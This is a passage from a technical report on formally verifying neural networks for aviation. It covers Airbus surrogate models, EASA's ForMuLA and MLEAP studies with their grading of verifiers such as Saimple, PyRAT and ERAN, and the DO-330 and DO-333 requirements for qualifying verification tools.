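The symbolic domain replaces intermediate values with formulas where it can. Neither it nor DeepPoly proves the property alone, but the combination does because it keeps the tighter bound at every node. Each improvement also tightens the bounds in later layers. PyRAT benefits in the same way from intersecting boxes and zonotopes. The difference equals twice the remaining runway length, so the proof also shows that the predicted distance never exceeds 2,165.

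This property concerns only the network. A surrogate that predicted a distance of 100 for every landing would also satisfy it, so checking the property can't replace comparing the network with the reference model.

Urban's second property compares pairs of inputs that differ only in altitude, on a runway of length 1,864, and requires the same advice for both. The analysis divides the other five inputs into box-shaped regions, runs forwards through the network, and settles each region where only one piece of advice is possible. For the rest, it works backwards from each piece of advice to the inputs that could produce it, and checks whether the inputs for different advice overlap. When it could halve each input's range only once, it completed 46.9% of the input space with the boxes domain and 90.6% with the combined domain. When it could halve the ranges a second time, the more precise combined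 domain covered the whole space in about two seconds, while boxes took almost nine seconds to cover 76.9%.

The property is false. With the weights on Urban's slides, the predicted distance for one counterexample is about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.15 at the highest, which is just over the runway length. Whether this is a fault depends on what the altitude input represents. Airport elevation does affect real landing distances, because aircraft land faster in thin air.

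Urban also found that splitting a region can make DeepPoly's bounds worse. The computed range of one output was −1,362 to 3,886 over the whole input region, but −2,159 to 4,480 over a smaller part of it. This can happen because DeepPoly chooses the slope of a ReLU's lower bounding line according to the ReLU's input interval. Splitting can change that slope, and the new one may lead to looser bounds after later layers. DECOMON's default method is equivalent to DeepPoly, so it can have the same problem. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the larger region's bounds wherever they are tighter, since they remain valid for every part of that region.

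### Stability of a network with 81 outputs

A different Airbus surrogate predicts stresses for aircraft maintenance. Maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had a similar history, and plan for the worst case. An operator that knew the stresses on each aircraft could replace its parts as needed, but the full simulations are too slow to run for every flight. The network that Ducoffe and colleagues verified takes 216 loads, returns 81 stresses, and has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU nodes.

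The property here is local stability, which involves only the network and therefore needs no bound on the reference model. Each load may change by up to 5% of its value. For a stress yᵢ predicted at the original point, the new prediction yᵢ′ must satisfy

|yᵢ′ − yᵢ| ≤ 1 if |yᵢ| ≤ 10, and |yᵢ′ − yᵢ| ≤ 0.05·|yᵢ| otherwise.

A point is stable only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits. Airbus used to check this by sampling random changes to the loads, but 216 loads that can each go up or down give about 10⁶⁵ combinations of extremes, too many to test them all.

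Some failures may reflect the strictness of the limits and not the network. Just above a stress of 10, the permitted change drops from 1 to 0.5, and it doesn't reach 1 again until the stress is 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found most of their counterexamples above 10. Loads can also counteract each other. If a stress were exactly 3a − 2b and both loads were 20, the stress would be 20 and the permitted change would be 1. Raising a by 5% and lowering b by 5% would bring the stress to 25, so even a perfect surrogate would violate the property. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

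Airobas, which runs attacks, DECOMON and an exact solver in turn, reached a definite result on all 1,000 test points for both networks below. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | Network trained for 2 epochs | Network trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks: proved unstable | 442 (44.2%) | 448 (44.8%) |
| DECOMON: proved stable | 554 (55.4%) | 529 (52.9%) |
| Exact solver: proved stable | 4 (0.4%) | 23 (2.3%) |
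| Exact solver: proved unstable | 0 | 0 |
| Time for the whole chain | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for the solver alone on all points | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

DECOMON settled nearly every point that the attacks left over, in about two seconds. For the longer-trained network, the solver took 307 of the chain's 320 seconds to check 23 points. Without DECOMON, the chain would have taken 580 seconds. The attacks found every unstable point, but Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find, and verification slower, as they make the networks more stable.

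The networks themselves did poorly, since almost half the test points are unstable. Longer training didn't help, and it made DECOMON's bounds less effective.

### Training for stability

In slides from November 2024 for ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, Ducoffe measures progress by the fooling rate, the share of test points at which an attack pushes an output beyond its limits. The rate was 44.2% for the network trained for 2 epochs. An attack may miss a counterexample, so the measured rate can be too low, and a rate of zero would not prove stability.

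One remedy is data augmentation, which adds the altered inputs that attacks produce to the training data. The training program labels each one with either the correct answer for the original input or the network's own prediction, moved back inside the limits if necessary. This trains the network on particular bad inputs but not on the rest of the region.

Certified training instead adds a penalty whenever DECOMON's bounds for the whole region fall outside the limits. For a predicted stress of 40, the limits are 38 and 42, so bounds of 37 and 41.5 would add a penalty only for the lower bound. Training also includes an ordinary accuracy loss, because a network that always gave the same answer would be stable but useless.

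Airbus and ANITI tried this on the five most troublesome outputs, with a separate network for each. Ducoffe reports that fooling rates dropped by 5–10% compared with the earlier models, and calls the results promising. It is unclear from the slides whether this means percentage points. From a rate of 40%, a 10-point drop would leave 30%, while a relative drop of 10% would leave 36%. Either way, many points could remain unstable. One would have to run DECOMON or the solver on the new networks to learn how many more points are provably stable.

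None of these studies reports a network in service. Engineers already use surrogates routinely in design work, but Ducoffe and colleagues described their stress networks in 2024 as research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was then developing for maintenance. The braking networks are research cases, and Urban's is a toy example. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), a doctoral thesis carried out with Airbus, Vidot concluded that certifying avionics based on machine learning was not yet achievable.

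## Two EASA research studies: ForMuLA and MLEAP

EASA has taken part in two research projects on how far proofs from neural network verifiers can satisfy its learning assurance objectives. It worked with Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft equipment, on ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), and they published their report in April 2023. Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a system has a property, so they include all the verifiers described so far. EASA commissioned the other project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), from a consortium of Numalis, Airbus Protect (a safety consultancy in the Airbus group) and LNE (the French national testing laboratory). MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024.

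### Three objectives for stability and robustness

Three objectives in EASA's concept paper concern how a network reacts to change:

- LM11 covers the stability of the training algorithm. Slightly different training data should not produce a very different network.
- LM12 covers the stability of the trained model. Small changes to ordinary inputs should not change its output much.
- LM13 covers the robustness of the trained model under adverse conditions, including edge and corner cases.

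An edge case lies at a limit of the operational design domain, such as the dimmest light in which a camera has to work. A corner case combines several of these conditions, for example dim light, rain and a dirty lens.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from Collins, uses "stability" for small disturbances around the training points and "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. The distinction matters for verifiers because they need a mathematically defined region. Such a region is easy to define around an ordinary image, but much harder to define for "a pedestrian in a Halloween costume", one of the adverse cases the MLEAP consortium suggests.

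### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

Collins contributed a deep convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate is for maintenance on the ground. An overestimate could leave a worn bearing in service too long, but the network doesn't control the aircraft.

Collins also entered networks of this kind as a benchmark in VNN-COMP, which Ladner and colleagues still included in 2026. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of property:

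- Robustness, which EASA would call stability, limits how far the estimate may move when the inputs change slightly from a given point.
- Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the inputs shift steadily one way. The benchmark uses shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point.
- If-then properties require the estimate to lie in one range whenever the inputs lie in others. Their difficulty depends on the width of the ranges.

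If the network predicts 200 hours for a bearing and the first property permits a deviation of 10 hours, small sensor errors must leave the estimate between 190 and 210 hours. A network whose estimate rose from 200 to 205 hours as the bearing's vibration got worse would pass this check but fail a monotonicity check.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how Collins verified an estimator of this type. The requirements apply to all the inputs the estimator may receive. To make verification practical, Kirov and colleagues replaced each global requirement with a set of local properties around the points of the test dataset. They wrote these properties as linear constraints and checked them by combining abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples.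 Airobas combines DECOMON and attacks in much the same way.

As with Airobas, the local proofs leave gaps between the test points. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties representative, but leave mathematical bounds on the error of this approximation to future work.

According to EASA, ForMuLA's main result is that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several key certification objectives. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality. The main obstacle was scale, and EASA calls for further research on models with many inputs. Ducoffe and colleagues, who verified Airbus's stress networks, cite the project as a concrete example of formal methods as a means of compliance.

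ForMuLA did not approve any verifier, and EASA stresses that the report recommends no specific methods or tools. Collins's list of useful verifiers, in Cofer's slides, includes the academic tools α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NNV and VeriNet. Collins also had a commercial interest in the project. According to the slides, one aim was "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area".

Cofer considers assurance up to level A, the most demanding level, possible for networks with a few numerical sensor inputs, each with a known range. This would require the full learning assurance process, including a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour. Formal methods are one way to provide that justification. Complex networks, such as those that process images, cannot yet meet the objectives of this process.

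In one of Cofer's examples, a verifier found unintended behaviour in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Collins used Marabou to prove that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the analysis also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### How MLEAP rated the methods

MLEAP had three parts: the quality of training data, generalisation to new data, and stability and robustness. The third part used ForMuLA as input. The first part illustrates how much of learning assurance a verifier cannot check. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate the effect of even a few of them. Experts still had to interpret the results.

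The consortium divided the available methods for assessing stability and robustness into three groups. Statistical methods calculate a measure, such as accuracy, over a sample. Formal methods include solvers, abstract interpretation and optimisation. Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarks and "a posteriori testing", in which people judge a system's outputs. EASA's MLEAP report grades each method with one or two plus signs for each property the method can assess. This table combines the grades for the three groups.

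| Property | Statistical measures | Formal methods | Empirical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | + or ++ | not applicable | + for benchmarks only |
| Stability of the trained model | + or ++ | ++ | + |
| Robustness of the inference model | + or ++ | ++ | + |
| Bias | + or ++ | + | + |
| Variance | + or ++ | + | + |
| Relevance | not applicable | ++ for abstract interpretation, + for optimisation | ++ for a posteriori testing, + for benchmarks |
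| Reachability | not applicable | ++ for abstract interpretation, + for the others | + for benchmarks, field trials only in small domains |

The inference model is the version of the network that runs in the final system. Formal methods can't assess the training algorithm because a verifier analyses a finished network, which doesn't show what training would have produced from other data.

The single plus for bias and variance is generous. Bias is a model's systematic error, so measuring it requires knowing the correct outputs. Variance is how much the predictions depend on the particular training sample, so measuring it requires several trained networks. The consortium explains how formal methods can prove stability, relevance and reachability, but not how they would apply to bias or variance.

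The relevance grade depends on the "abstract gradient", which Numalis worked with the European Space Agency to define in 2021 and 2022. Explanation methods often use the ordinary gradient, which measures how strongly an output reacts to each input at a single point. The abstract gradient bounds this reaction over a whole region. For example, the gradient of x² is 2x. For x between 1 and 3, it lies in [2, 6], so raising x always raises the output. For x between −1 and 3, it lies in [−2, 6], so raising x can raise or lower the output. Numalis had not published the work when the MLEAP report came out, so outsiders could not check the method behind the grade.

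According to the consortium, most of the formal tools that scale best use abstract interpretation, though their capacity varies widely. Few tools can process language models, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a small change to a sentence.

### Grades for ten tools

The consortium also surveyed ten formal tools, including PyRAT and Saimple. It did not cover DECOMON, even though Airbus Protect belongs to the same group as DECOMON's developers.

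| Tool | Stability of the trained model | Stability of the inference model | Relevance | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saimple | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| PyRAT, ERAN, ReluVal, α,β-CROWN | ++ | + | not applicable | + |
| Marabou, DNNV | + | + | not applicable | + |
| MIPVerify | + | + | not applicable | no grade |
| nnenum | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | ++ |
| Saver | + | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

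Saimple is the only tool with two plus signs for the inference model and the only one with any grade for relevance. The consortium based the grades on each tool's method, its documentation and "our general knowledge of the tool". It did not run all ten tools on a common set of problems.

The two sets of grades also use different terms. The grades for methods include a column for the robustness of the inference model, while those for tools include one for its stability. EASA treats robustness and stability as separate objectives, so it is unclear whether a tool's stability grade counts towards LM12 or LM13.

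The entry for nnenum is hard to defend. Verifiers handle a stability property as another pair of constraints on the inputs and outputs, and nnenum accepts such constraints. The consortium itself later used nnenum to address LM12 for ACAS Xu.

The consortium rates Saimple and PyRAT best for scalability because they can process networks with tens of millions of parameters. But the size of the networks a tool can process is a poor guide to which properties it can prove. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN decided more properties than PyRAT on the CIFAR-100 image networks. The consortium also rates Saimple highest for ease of access because it is the only tool that companies can use as an online service and connect to their automated development pipelines.

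None of the grades covers protection against rounding error or evidence that a tool's own code is correct. An applicant could therefore use the survey to shortlist tools, but not to justify relying on their "true" verdicts.

### Retraining on slightly different data

The consortium then tried the objectives on three open-source examples and MLEAP's three aviation cases. It used different verifiers for different cases and never ran PyRAT.

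| Case | Network | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Craters in images from a space mission | small convolutional classifier | ERAN |
| Cars and pedestrians | tiny YOLOv3 detector | Saimple |
| Heart rhythms | time-series classifier | Saimple |
| Damage to aircraft | YOLOv5 detector | Saimple |
| Air traffic control speech | Wav2Vec transcriber | Saimple |
| Drone collision avoidance | ACAS Xu networks | nnenum |

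Meeting LM11 requires many training runs but no verifier. For the crater classifier, the consortium removed training images step by step and retrained the network each time. Accuracy started at about 97%, and sometimes changed by up to 20% and then recovered. In one case, it fell after the consortium had removed about 10% of the images, mostly of craters seen from directly above. It recovered at 12%, after the consortium had removed more images of craters seen at about 30 degrees. The consortium concluded that the network had learned two subclasses of crater and became less accurate when one outnumbered the other.

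It also removed one image of each class at a time, and some removals caused large drops. For the heart-rhythm network, removing a single recording per class raised or lowered test accuracy by around 10%, although each class had 50,000 recordings.

One recording in 50,000 is unlikely to have such a large effect. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce networks with different accuracy. Retraining several times without removing any recordings would show how much accuracy varies through randomness alone. The consortium reports no such comparison, so its results may reflect the randomness of training more than sensitivity to the data.

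Retraining larger networks was impractical. The full speech network did not fit in the 16 GB of memory on the project's graphics processor, and one training run on ordinary processors would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. A smaller version with 95 million parameters trained in ten hours on the graphics processor, but it was useless because it made about as many errors as there were words. The consortium warns that an auditor checking LM11 might need access to the applicant's computers or equally expensive ones.

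The damage detector was quicker to test. Its developers had trained it on a large public dataset and then fine-tuned it for a few minutes on Airbus images, so the consortium repeated only the fine-tuning. Precision on one class of dent stayed at around 55% even when the consortium removed more than 60% of the Airbus images. The test did not measure the stability of the original training, which took four days.

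### Proofs about crater images

The crater network would help a spacecraft avoid craters when landing. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image as input, so it is far smaller than most vision networks. The consortium modified ERAN to handle disturbances specific to this camera.

It first let every pixel vary at once. With a variation of 1, ERAN proved stability for 1,129 of 1,312 images (86%) with zonotopes and for 1,212 (92%) with polytopes, a more precise kind of set. With a variation of 2, the numbers fell to 72 (5%) and 157 (12%).

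The consortium then modelled two defects that might appear in the camera's images. Gamma radiation can leave a bright straight line on the image, and light reflected in the lens can leave a grey disc with a white rim, called a halo. The table shows the share of images for which ERAN proved stability. "Intensity" is the maximum change, on a scale where 255 is the difference between black and white.

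| Defect | Intensity | All images | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation line | 15 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Radiation line | 95 | 90.1% | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Radiation line | 255 | 50.3% | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| Halo | 1 | 83.6% | 97.4% | 63.0% |
| Halo | 5 | 59.9% | 87.0% | 19.3% |
| Halo | 10 | 33.4% | 45.4% | 15.4% |

ERAN proved for half the images that even a radiation line at full intensity could not change the decision. A line one pixel wide across the image affects only about 32 of its 1,024 pixels. In the first layers of a convolutional network, each node depends on only a small patch of the image, so a line leaves many nodes unaffected. Noise over the whole image can make ReLUs unstable everywhere.

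These proofs are closer to real operating conditions than proofs about arbitrary noise, but each covers only a line in the modelled position. The operational design domain allows any number of lines anywhere in the image. Covering a single line fully would require repeating the proof for every position and angle, and combinations of lines would multiply the cases.

The consortium attributes the difference between the two classes to inadequate training on one of them. That is plausible, but a missing proof doesn't show that the network is unstable, because ERAN's bounds may be looser for that class. An attack that found many counterexamples in that class would support the consortium's explanation.

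### Detectors with millions of possible boxes

An object detector locates objects and classifies them. The YOLO networks propose many boxes, each with a class and an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain an object, and the software displays only the boxes that score above a threshold. The consortium used Saimple on a small version of YOLOv3 with colour images of 640 by 640 pixels. It applied noise to between 1% and 15% of each image, around selected boxes, and the analysis took 15 to 75 minutes per image.

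Saimple computes bounds for every box, including those the detector would normally hide. The consortium says there are millions of these boxes and found that the results could fill several hundred gigabytes. It therefore recommends filtering boxes by the upper or lower bound on their objectness.

Which bound matters depends on the property. Proving that a detected pedestrian stays visible requires the lower bound on the box's objectness to be above the threshold. Proving that no false pedestrian appears requires the upper bound on every hidden box's objectness to be below the threshold. A filter that kept only boxes with a high lower bound would discard the upper bounds needed for the second proof.

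The consortium reports the computing time but not how many detections Saimple proved stable. The experiment therefore shows that Saimple can process such a network but gives little indication of how useful the resulting bounds are.

### Heart rhythms and wrong labels

The heart-rhythm network sorts recordings into five classes. It was right at least 97% of the time for three of them and between 78% and 80% for the other two. The consortium used Saimple to check the stability of every recording at two levels of noise. The consortium reported that, at the higher level, more than two thirds of the recordings in one of the two less accurate classes were unstable. If this count includes recordings for which Saimple's result was inconclusive, the true share may be lower.

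Several of the unstable recordings had the wrong label. Some, for example, lacked the main spike of the heartbeat. The consortium suggests checking stability across a whole dataset to find such errors, because a network tends to be less stable around mislabeled examples.

A verifier can't show whether the label or the network is wrong, so engineers can't tell from the check alone whether to change the label or keep it and train the network better. The check can still save time by directing experts to a small number of suspicious examples. The analysis doesn't need to be sound for this purpose, because an expert makes the final decision.

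### Dents in an aircraft's skin

Within the project, the visual inspection case came closest to a real industrial application of Saimple. Airbus wants to detect dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft with 95% accuracy. The network is a version of YOLOv5 with more than 21 million parameters, fine-tuned on 3,695 Airbus images.

The original network used SiLU, a smooth activation function equal to x multiplied by the sigmoid of x. SiLU is curved everywhere, so approximating it takes a lot of computation. For the formal analysis, the consortium replaced it with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. Like ReLU, LeakyReLU has a single bend.

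The replacement raised average precision, a standard measure for detectors, from 52.1% to 80.1% on the class labelled "dent_al" but lowered it from 66.9% to 14.6% on "dent_lb". The consortium advises using the new version mainly for "dent_al".

It then ran Saimple on 48 randomly chosen test images, in which the network had correctly classified 61 of 105 boxes. The disturbance covered each box, usually 40 to 50 pixels across, and a small margin around it. Each analysis took about 30 minutes. With a variation of around 1 in each pixel, all the boxes stayed stable, including those the network had misclassified. Even with a single brightness value per pixel, which could fall by 1, stay the same or rise by 1, an area of 50 by 50 pixels would have 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹¹⁹³. With larger variations, Saimple's bounds were too loose to give a meaningful result.

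The bounds were also wider for uncertain detections than for confident ones. In one photograph, the objectness of a clear dent stayed between 0.9296 and 0.9297, while that of a doubtful one ranged from 0.4477 to 0.4616. If the detector displayed only boxes above 0.45, these bounds could not guarantee that it would still display the doubtful dent. The consortium found that boxes with objectness below 0.5 had intervals about a hundred times as wide as those above 0.9, and says this needs further study.

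For LM13, the consortium tested the network on 522 images with increasing blur, noise and brightness. Performance fell sharply under most of these disturbances. Each of the nine motion-blur steps lengthened the smear by 10 pixels, so from the fifth step a typical dent smeared over at least its own width. Failure at that level is unsurprising, and an engineer would first have to decide whether such photographs belong to the operational design domain.

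These tests used the original SiLU network, but the proofs were about the LeakyReLU version. The evidence for LM12 and LM13 therefore comes from two different networks, one of which performs badly on a class of dent that the other detects fairly well. In a certification project, an applicant would have to choose one version and collect all the evidence for it.

### Transcribing air traffic control

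In the speech case, the consortium applied Saimple to Wav2Vec, a network that turns recordings into text. It calls this a world first for formal methods. The analysis checked whether a word would stay in the transcript after a small change in the volume at every instant of the recording.

For the words "thank you", Saimple proved stability at all four noise levels, from 0.00001 to 0.008. If the recordings use the common scale from −1 to 1, the highest level is 0.8% of the maximum volume. The consortium could not find the level at which the transcript would change, because it ran out of computing capacity first.

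Saimple also computed which parts of a recording influenced each word. When the network transcribed "I report when ready" as "and report when ready", the wrong word depended on a larger part of the recording than expected. The consortium acknowledges that engineers don't yet know how to interpret such results or use them to improve a design.

The published record of this experiment is also inconsistent about which recording was analysed. The consortium introduces one recording, in which a pilot asks where to leave the runway after landing. Its first analysis shows the words "minimum climb speed", and a later one concerns the words "thank you". The consortium presents both as analyses of that recording, but neither phrase occurs in the original transcript. A certification reviewer would need to know which input each proof covers, although the mix-up doesn't mean that Saimple's bounds are wrong.

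For LM13, the consortium sped up 3,595 recordings and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Wav2Vec and an older system, KALDI, performed reasonably well until the recordings were about 25% shorter. Beyond that, KALDI's error rate rose faster than Wav2Vec's. But on recordings with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, KALDI's error rate was already between 0.88 and 0.91 at normal speed. The project's target was 0.1, so the additional tests at higher speeds are weak evidence of how robust a usable system would be.

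### ACAS Xu in MLEAP

For drone collision avoidance, the consortium ran nnenum on the ten standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The tool proved seven of them and found counterexamples to the other three, including 35 to the second property.

nnenum divides the input region wherever a ReLU changes state, which makes it exact for these small networks. Its drawback is that it returns counterexamples for a false property without separating the safe parts of the region from the unsafe ones. The consortium would have liked such a map so that a backup system could take over in the unsafe parts. The 2021 hybrid design gets one by dividing the input space into boxes before verification.

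The consortium draws broader conclusions from this experiment than the results support. It argues that the networks satisfy LM12 almost automatically because their response is linear. But ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, and the pieces can be very steep, as in the three-ReLU network whose output spikes between two test points.

The MLEAP report also presents the experiment as evidence that formal methods can verify that two aircraft stay apart over several decisions. But each of the ten properties is an open-loop check of a single decision. The consortium describes closed-loop analysis elsewhere but does not report carrying it out for this experiment.

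For LM13, the consortium reasons that if the whole domain is safe, its edge and corner cases must be safe too. The logic is sound, and being able to use it is an advantage of networks with few inputs. But the ten properties don't cover the whole domain, and three of them are false.

### Recommendations and their limits

The consortium recommends statistical methods for LM11, formal methods for LM12, and statistical or empirical methods for LM13. It gave formal methods two plus signs for robustness (LM13) but doesn't recommend them as the main method there. This fits the experiments, in which every LM13 result for vision and speech came from ordinary tests.

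For LM12, the consortium argues that a verifier may cover the complete operational design domain of a network with few inputs. For networks with many inputs, it sees formal methods mainly as a way to find specific weaknesses. It reports useful proofs where engineers can define the disturbance precisely and the disturbance does not affect every input at once. The crater results support this, as does the failure to prove anything useful about larger disturbances to the dent detector.

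Numalis led the robustness work and had a direct interest in these findings because it sells Saimple, one of the tools assessed. Its chief executive co-wrote the report. Saimple received the best grades in a survey based partly on the assessors' own knowledge, and the conclusions name it as an example of the industrial product needed to handle every use case with one tool.

The experiments can't test that conclusion because the consortium never ran two verifiers on the same problem. It used Saimple for the large networks, ERAN for the crater network and nnenum for the collision-avoidance networks. It could, for instance, have run Saimple, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN on the crater network and the 1,312 images for which ERAN's results were available. This would have shown which tool proved the most, and might have exposed a false proof.

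However, the consortium published results unflattering to Saimple, including the useless bounds for larger disturbances, the enormous output files and the unfinished speech analysis. It also used competitors' tools for two cases. The experiments are therefore credible evidence of what Saimple could process in 2024, but much weaker evidence that it is better than other tools, and they don't establish that its proofs are correct.

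The executive summary of *MLEAP* has EASA's name on the cover, but its disclaimer states that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect EASA's. It adds that nobody should rely on the document as a commitment binding on the agency. A good grade for a verifier therefore does not indicate that EASA would accept the verifier's output.

### From the studies to EASA's guidance

According to EASA, MLEAP's first findings contributed to Issue 2 of the concept paper, and the final report was meant to support rulemaking task RMT.0742 and the agency's work with EUROCAE. Issue 2 came out two months before the final report, so it could draw only on interim results.

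According to EASA, ForMuLA addressed stability objectives from Issue 1 that the agency had refined in its draft of Issue 2, and it identified formal methods as an efficient means of compliance for some objectives. EASA had supported this approach before either project. Ducoffe and colleagues cite its first guidance, from December 2021, as advocating formal methods for verifying trained and deployed models. The two studies added examples of the approach and showed its practical limits.

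## What tool qualification requires and what the three tools have published

ForMuLA and MLEAP explored what verifiers can prove about aviation networks, but neither project checked whether the verifiers' own code is correct. Certification projects do that through tool qualification. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, an automated tool used to meet a DO-178C objective needs qualification if nobody verifies its output. Running the network can't confirm a "true" verdict, so a project that relies on one from PyRAT, DECOMON or Saimple has to qualify the tool.

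### How strict the rules are

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the airborne software is and on what the tool's output replaces. A code generator can insert an error into the software, so it must meet TQL-1 for level A software. A verifier can normally only miss an existing error. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that TQL-5 is enough for a verifier if the applicant uses its result only for the check it performs. If the applicant also uses the result to drop other checks, the tool must meet TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

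The rules could be stricter still for the hybrid ACAS Xu design, where the verdicts decide which table entries the aircraft stores. Pothon puts tools that generate parameter data in the same category as code generators, so an authority might apply the stricter rules to a program that turned verdicts directly into the stored file.

A user can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any data from its developer. TQL-4 requires a description of every function in the tool, details of its architecture, and evidence that the tool works as described. An applicant could try to write this material for DECOMON from its source code, but PyRAT and Saimple are closed source, so the applicant would need help from CEA for PyRAT and from Numalis for Saimple.

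Qualification also covers only the system whose certification plan names the tool. A later project can reuse the evidence if it has the same tool version, environment and operational requirements, and needs the same qualification level or a lower one.

### What an applicant has to produce

Even at TQL-5, DO-330 requires a good deal of evidence:

- The applicant writes operational requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do.
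- The applicant states the conditions under which the tool's results are valid. For analysers of conventional code, AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kit* (2025) mentions unsupported hardware options and code constructs. For a neural network verifier, the list would include unsupported layers and number formats.
- The applicant tests the tool against the requirements on the machine and with the libraries that the project will use.
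- The applicant identifies and archives the exact version of the tool and the material that belongs to it.
- The applicant analyses the tool's known problems and decides whether any of them affects the requirements. Pothon concedes that this can be difficult without data from the developer.

The applicant must also show that the requirements suit the credit claimed. If a project needs proofs about 8-bit networks, passing every test on 32-bit networks doesn't show that a tool meets the project's needs. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the requirements must also be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. FAS's *Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) discusses this objective.

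*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes how qualification at Airbus depends on the tool's options and on the processor, operating system and libraries of the machine that runs it. Engineers have to repeat all the tests for each combination. DECOMON has seven methods and three possible backends, which makes 21 combinations, not counting operating systems or versions of Keras. PyRAT can choose automatically between two numerical libraries, NumPy and PyTorch, according to the size of the input. A project could avoid much of this work by fixing one configuration. Airbus instead automated it with a process manager that checks whether a tool is already qualified for a given machine and set of options, and runs the qualification tests if it isn't.

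### Tests that can expose a false proof

A qualification test needs a known correct answer, which a small network can provide. For example, the network that computes the absolute value of x for x in [−1, 1] has a maximum output of exactly 1. One operational requirement might be: "The tool shall report a property as proved only if the real-valued network satisfies it everywhere in the input region."

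True properties such as "y is at most 1.5" can't test this requirement, because a program that always answered "true" would pass. The suite needs false properties, including some that are false by only a small margin. Suppose a bug makes the upper bound 1% too low, so that the verifier computes 0.99 instead of 1. It would still pass a test with "y is at most 0.5", because 0.99 is above that limit. A test with "y is at most 0.999" would expose the bug, because the verifier would wrongly prove that property.

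PyRAT's initial attacks could hide the same bug by finding the counterexample x = 1 before the faulty calculation begins. The suite would therefore need runs with the attacks switched off, as in Tsao and Talbot's experiment on rounding. It would also need such tests for every type of layer, abstract domain and splitting method that the project uses.

### DO-333 and the soundness argument

No finite set of tests can show that a verifier never reports a false proof. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, therefore adds requirements for the method itself. Brown, Delseny and colleagues set out three of them in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, while the supplement was still in preparation:

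1. Every notation in the analysis must have a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
2. The applicant must justify that the method is sound.
3. The applicant must describe and justify every assumption, for example about the target computer or the range of the data.

The published supplement still emphasizes soundness. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, the supplement accepts a method as formal analysis only if the method never declares a false property true.

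ONNX files are precise enough to meet the first requirement for a proof about the real-valued function, but a proof about floating-point execution would also need details the files omit, such as the order of additions.

The second requirement would be hard to meet with PyRAT's GPU mode because Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that it loses soundness for real-number arithmetic. An applicant could use that mode to explore a network quickly, then repeat the important proofs on a CPU. An applicant using DECOMON would have to add an argument about rounding. Reviewers also need to understand soundness well, and according to Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts computer science seminars, most practising engineers do not.

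DO-333 also sets conditions for replacing tests with proofs. The applicant must show that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. If the proof is about source code, the applicant must also show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. A neural network project likewise has to show that the listed properties cover everything the network should do, and that properties proved for the trained network still hold for the program on board.

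### Caveat and Astrée at Airbus

Airbus has already taken a formal tool, CEA's Caveat, through qualification. Caveat proves that a C function meets its formal specification. Since 2002, Airbus has used it to replace unit tests, which check the results of one function at a time against its detailed requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that these proofs replaced some of the tests for critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. DO-178B, the standard at the time, did not provide for this, so Airbus agreed the method with the certification authorities. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 documents the A380 case.

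Airbus qualified Caveat as a "verification tool", the category that TQL-5 later replaced. Engineers choose representative cases and check that the tool gives the expected result for each, as Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. Airbus also had to convince the authorities that the proved properties covered everything the code could do.

A simple function shows why this was feasible. Suppose a function limits a control-surface command to between −30 and 30 degrees. Its specification has three cases: for commands below −30 the function returns −30, for commands above 30 it returns 30, and otherwise it returns the command unchanged. Every input falls into exactly one case, so the specification is complete, and a published language standard defines what the C code means. Airbus's developers already had to write detailed requirements for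 each function, but nobody writes such requirements for the nodes of a trained network.

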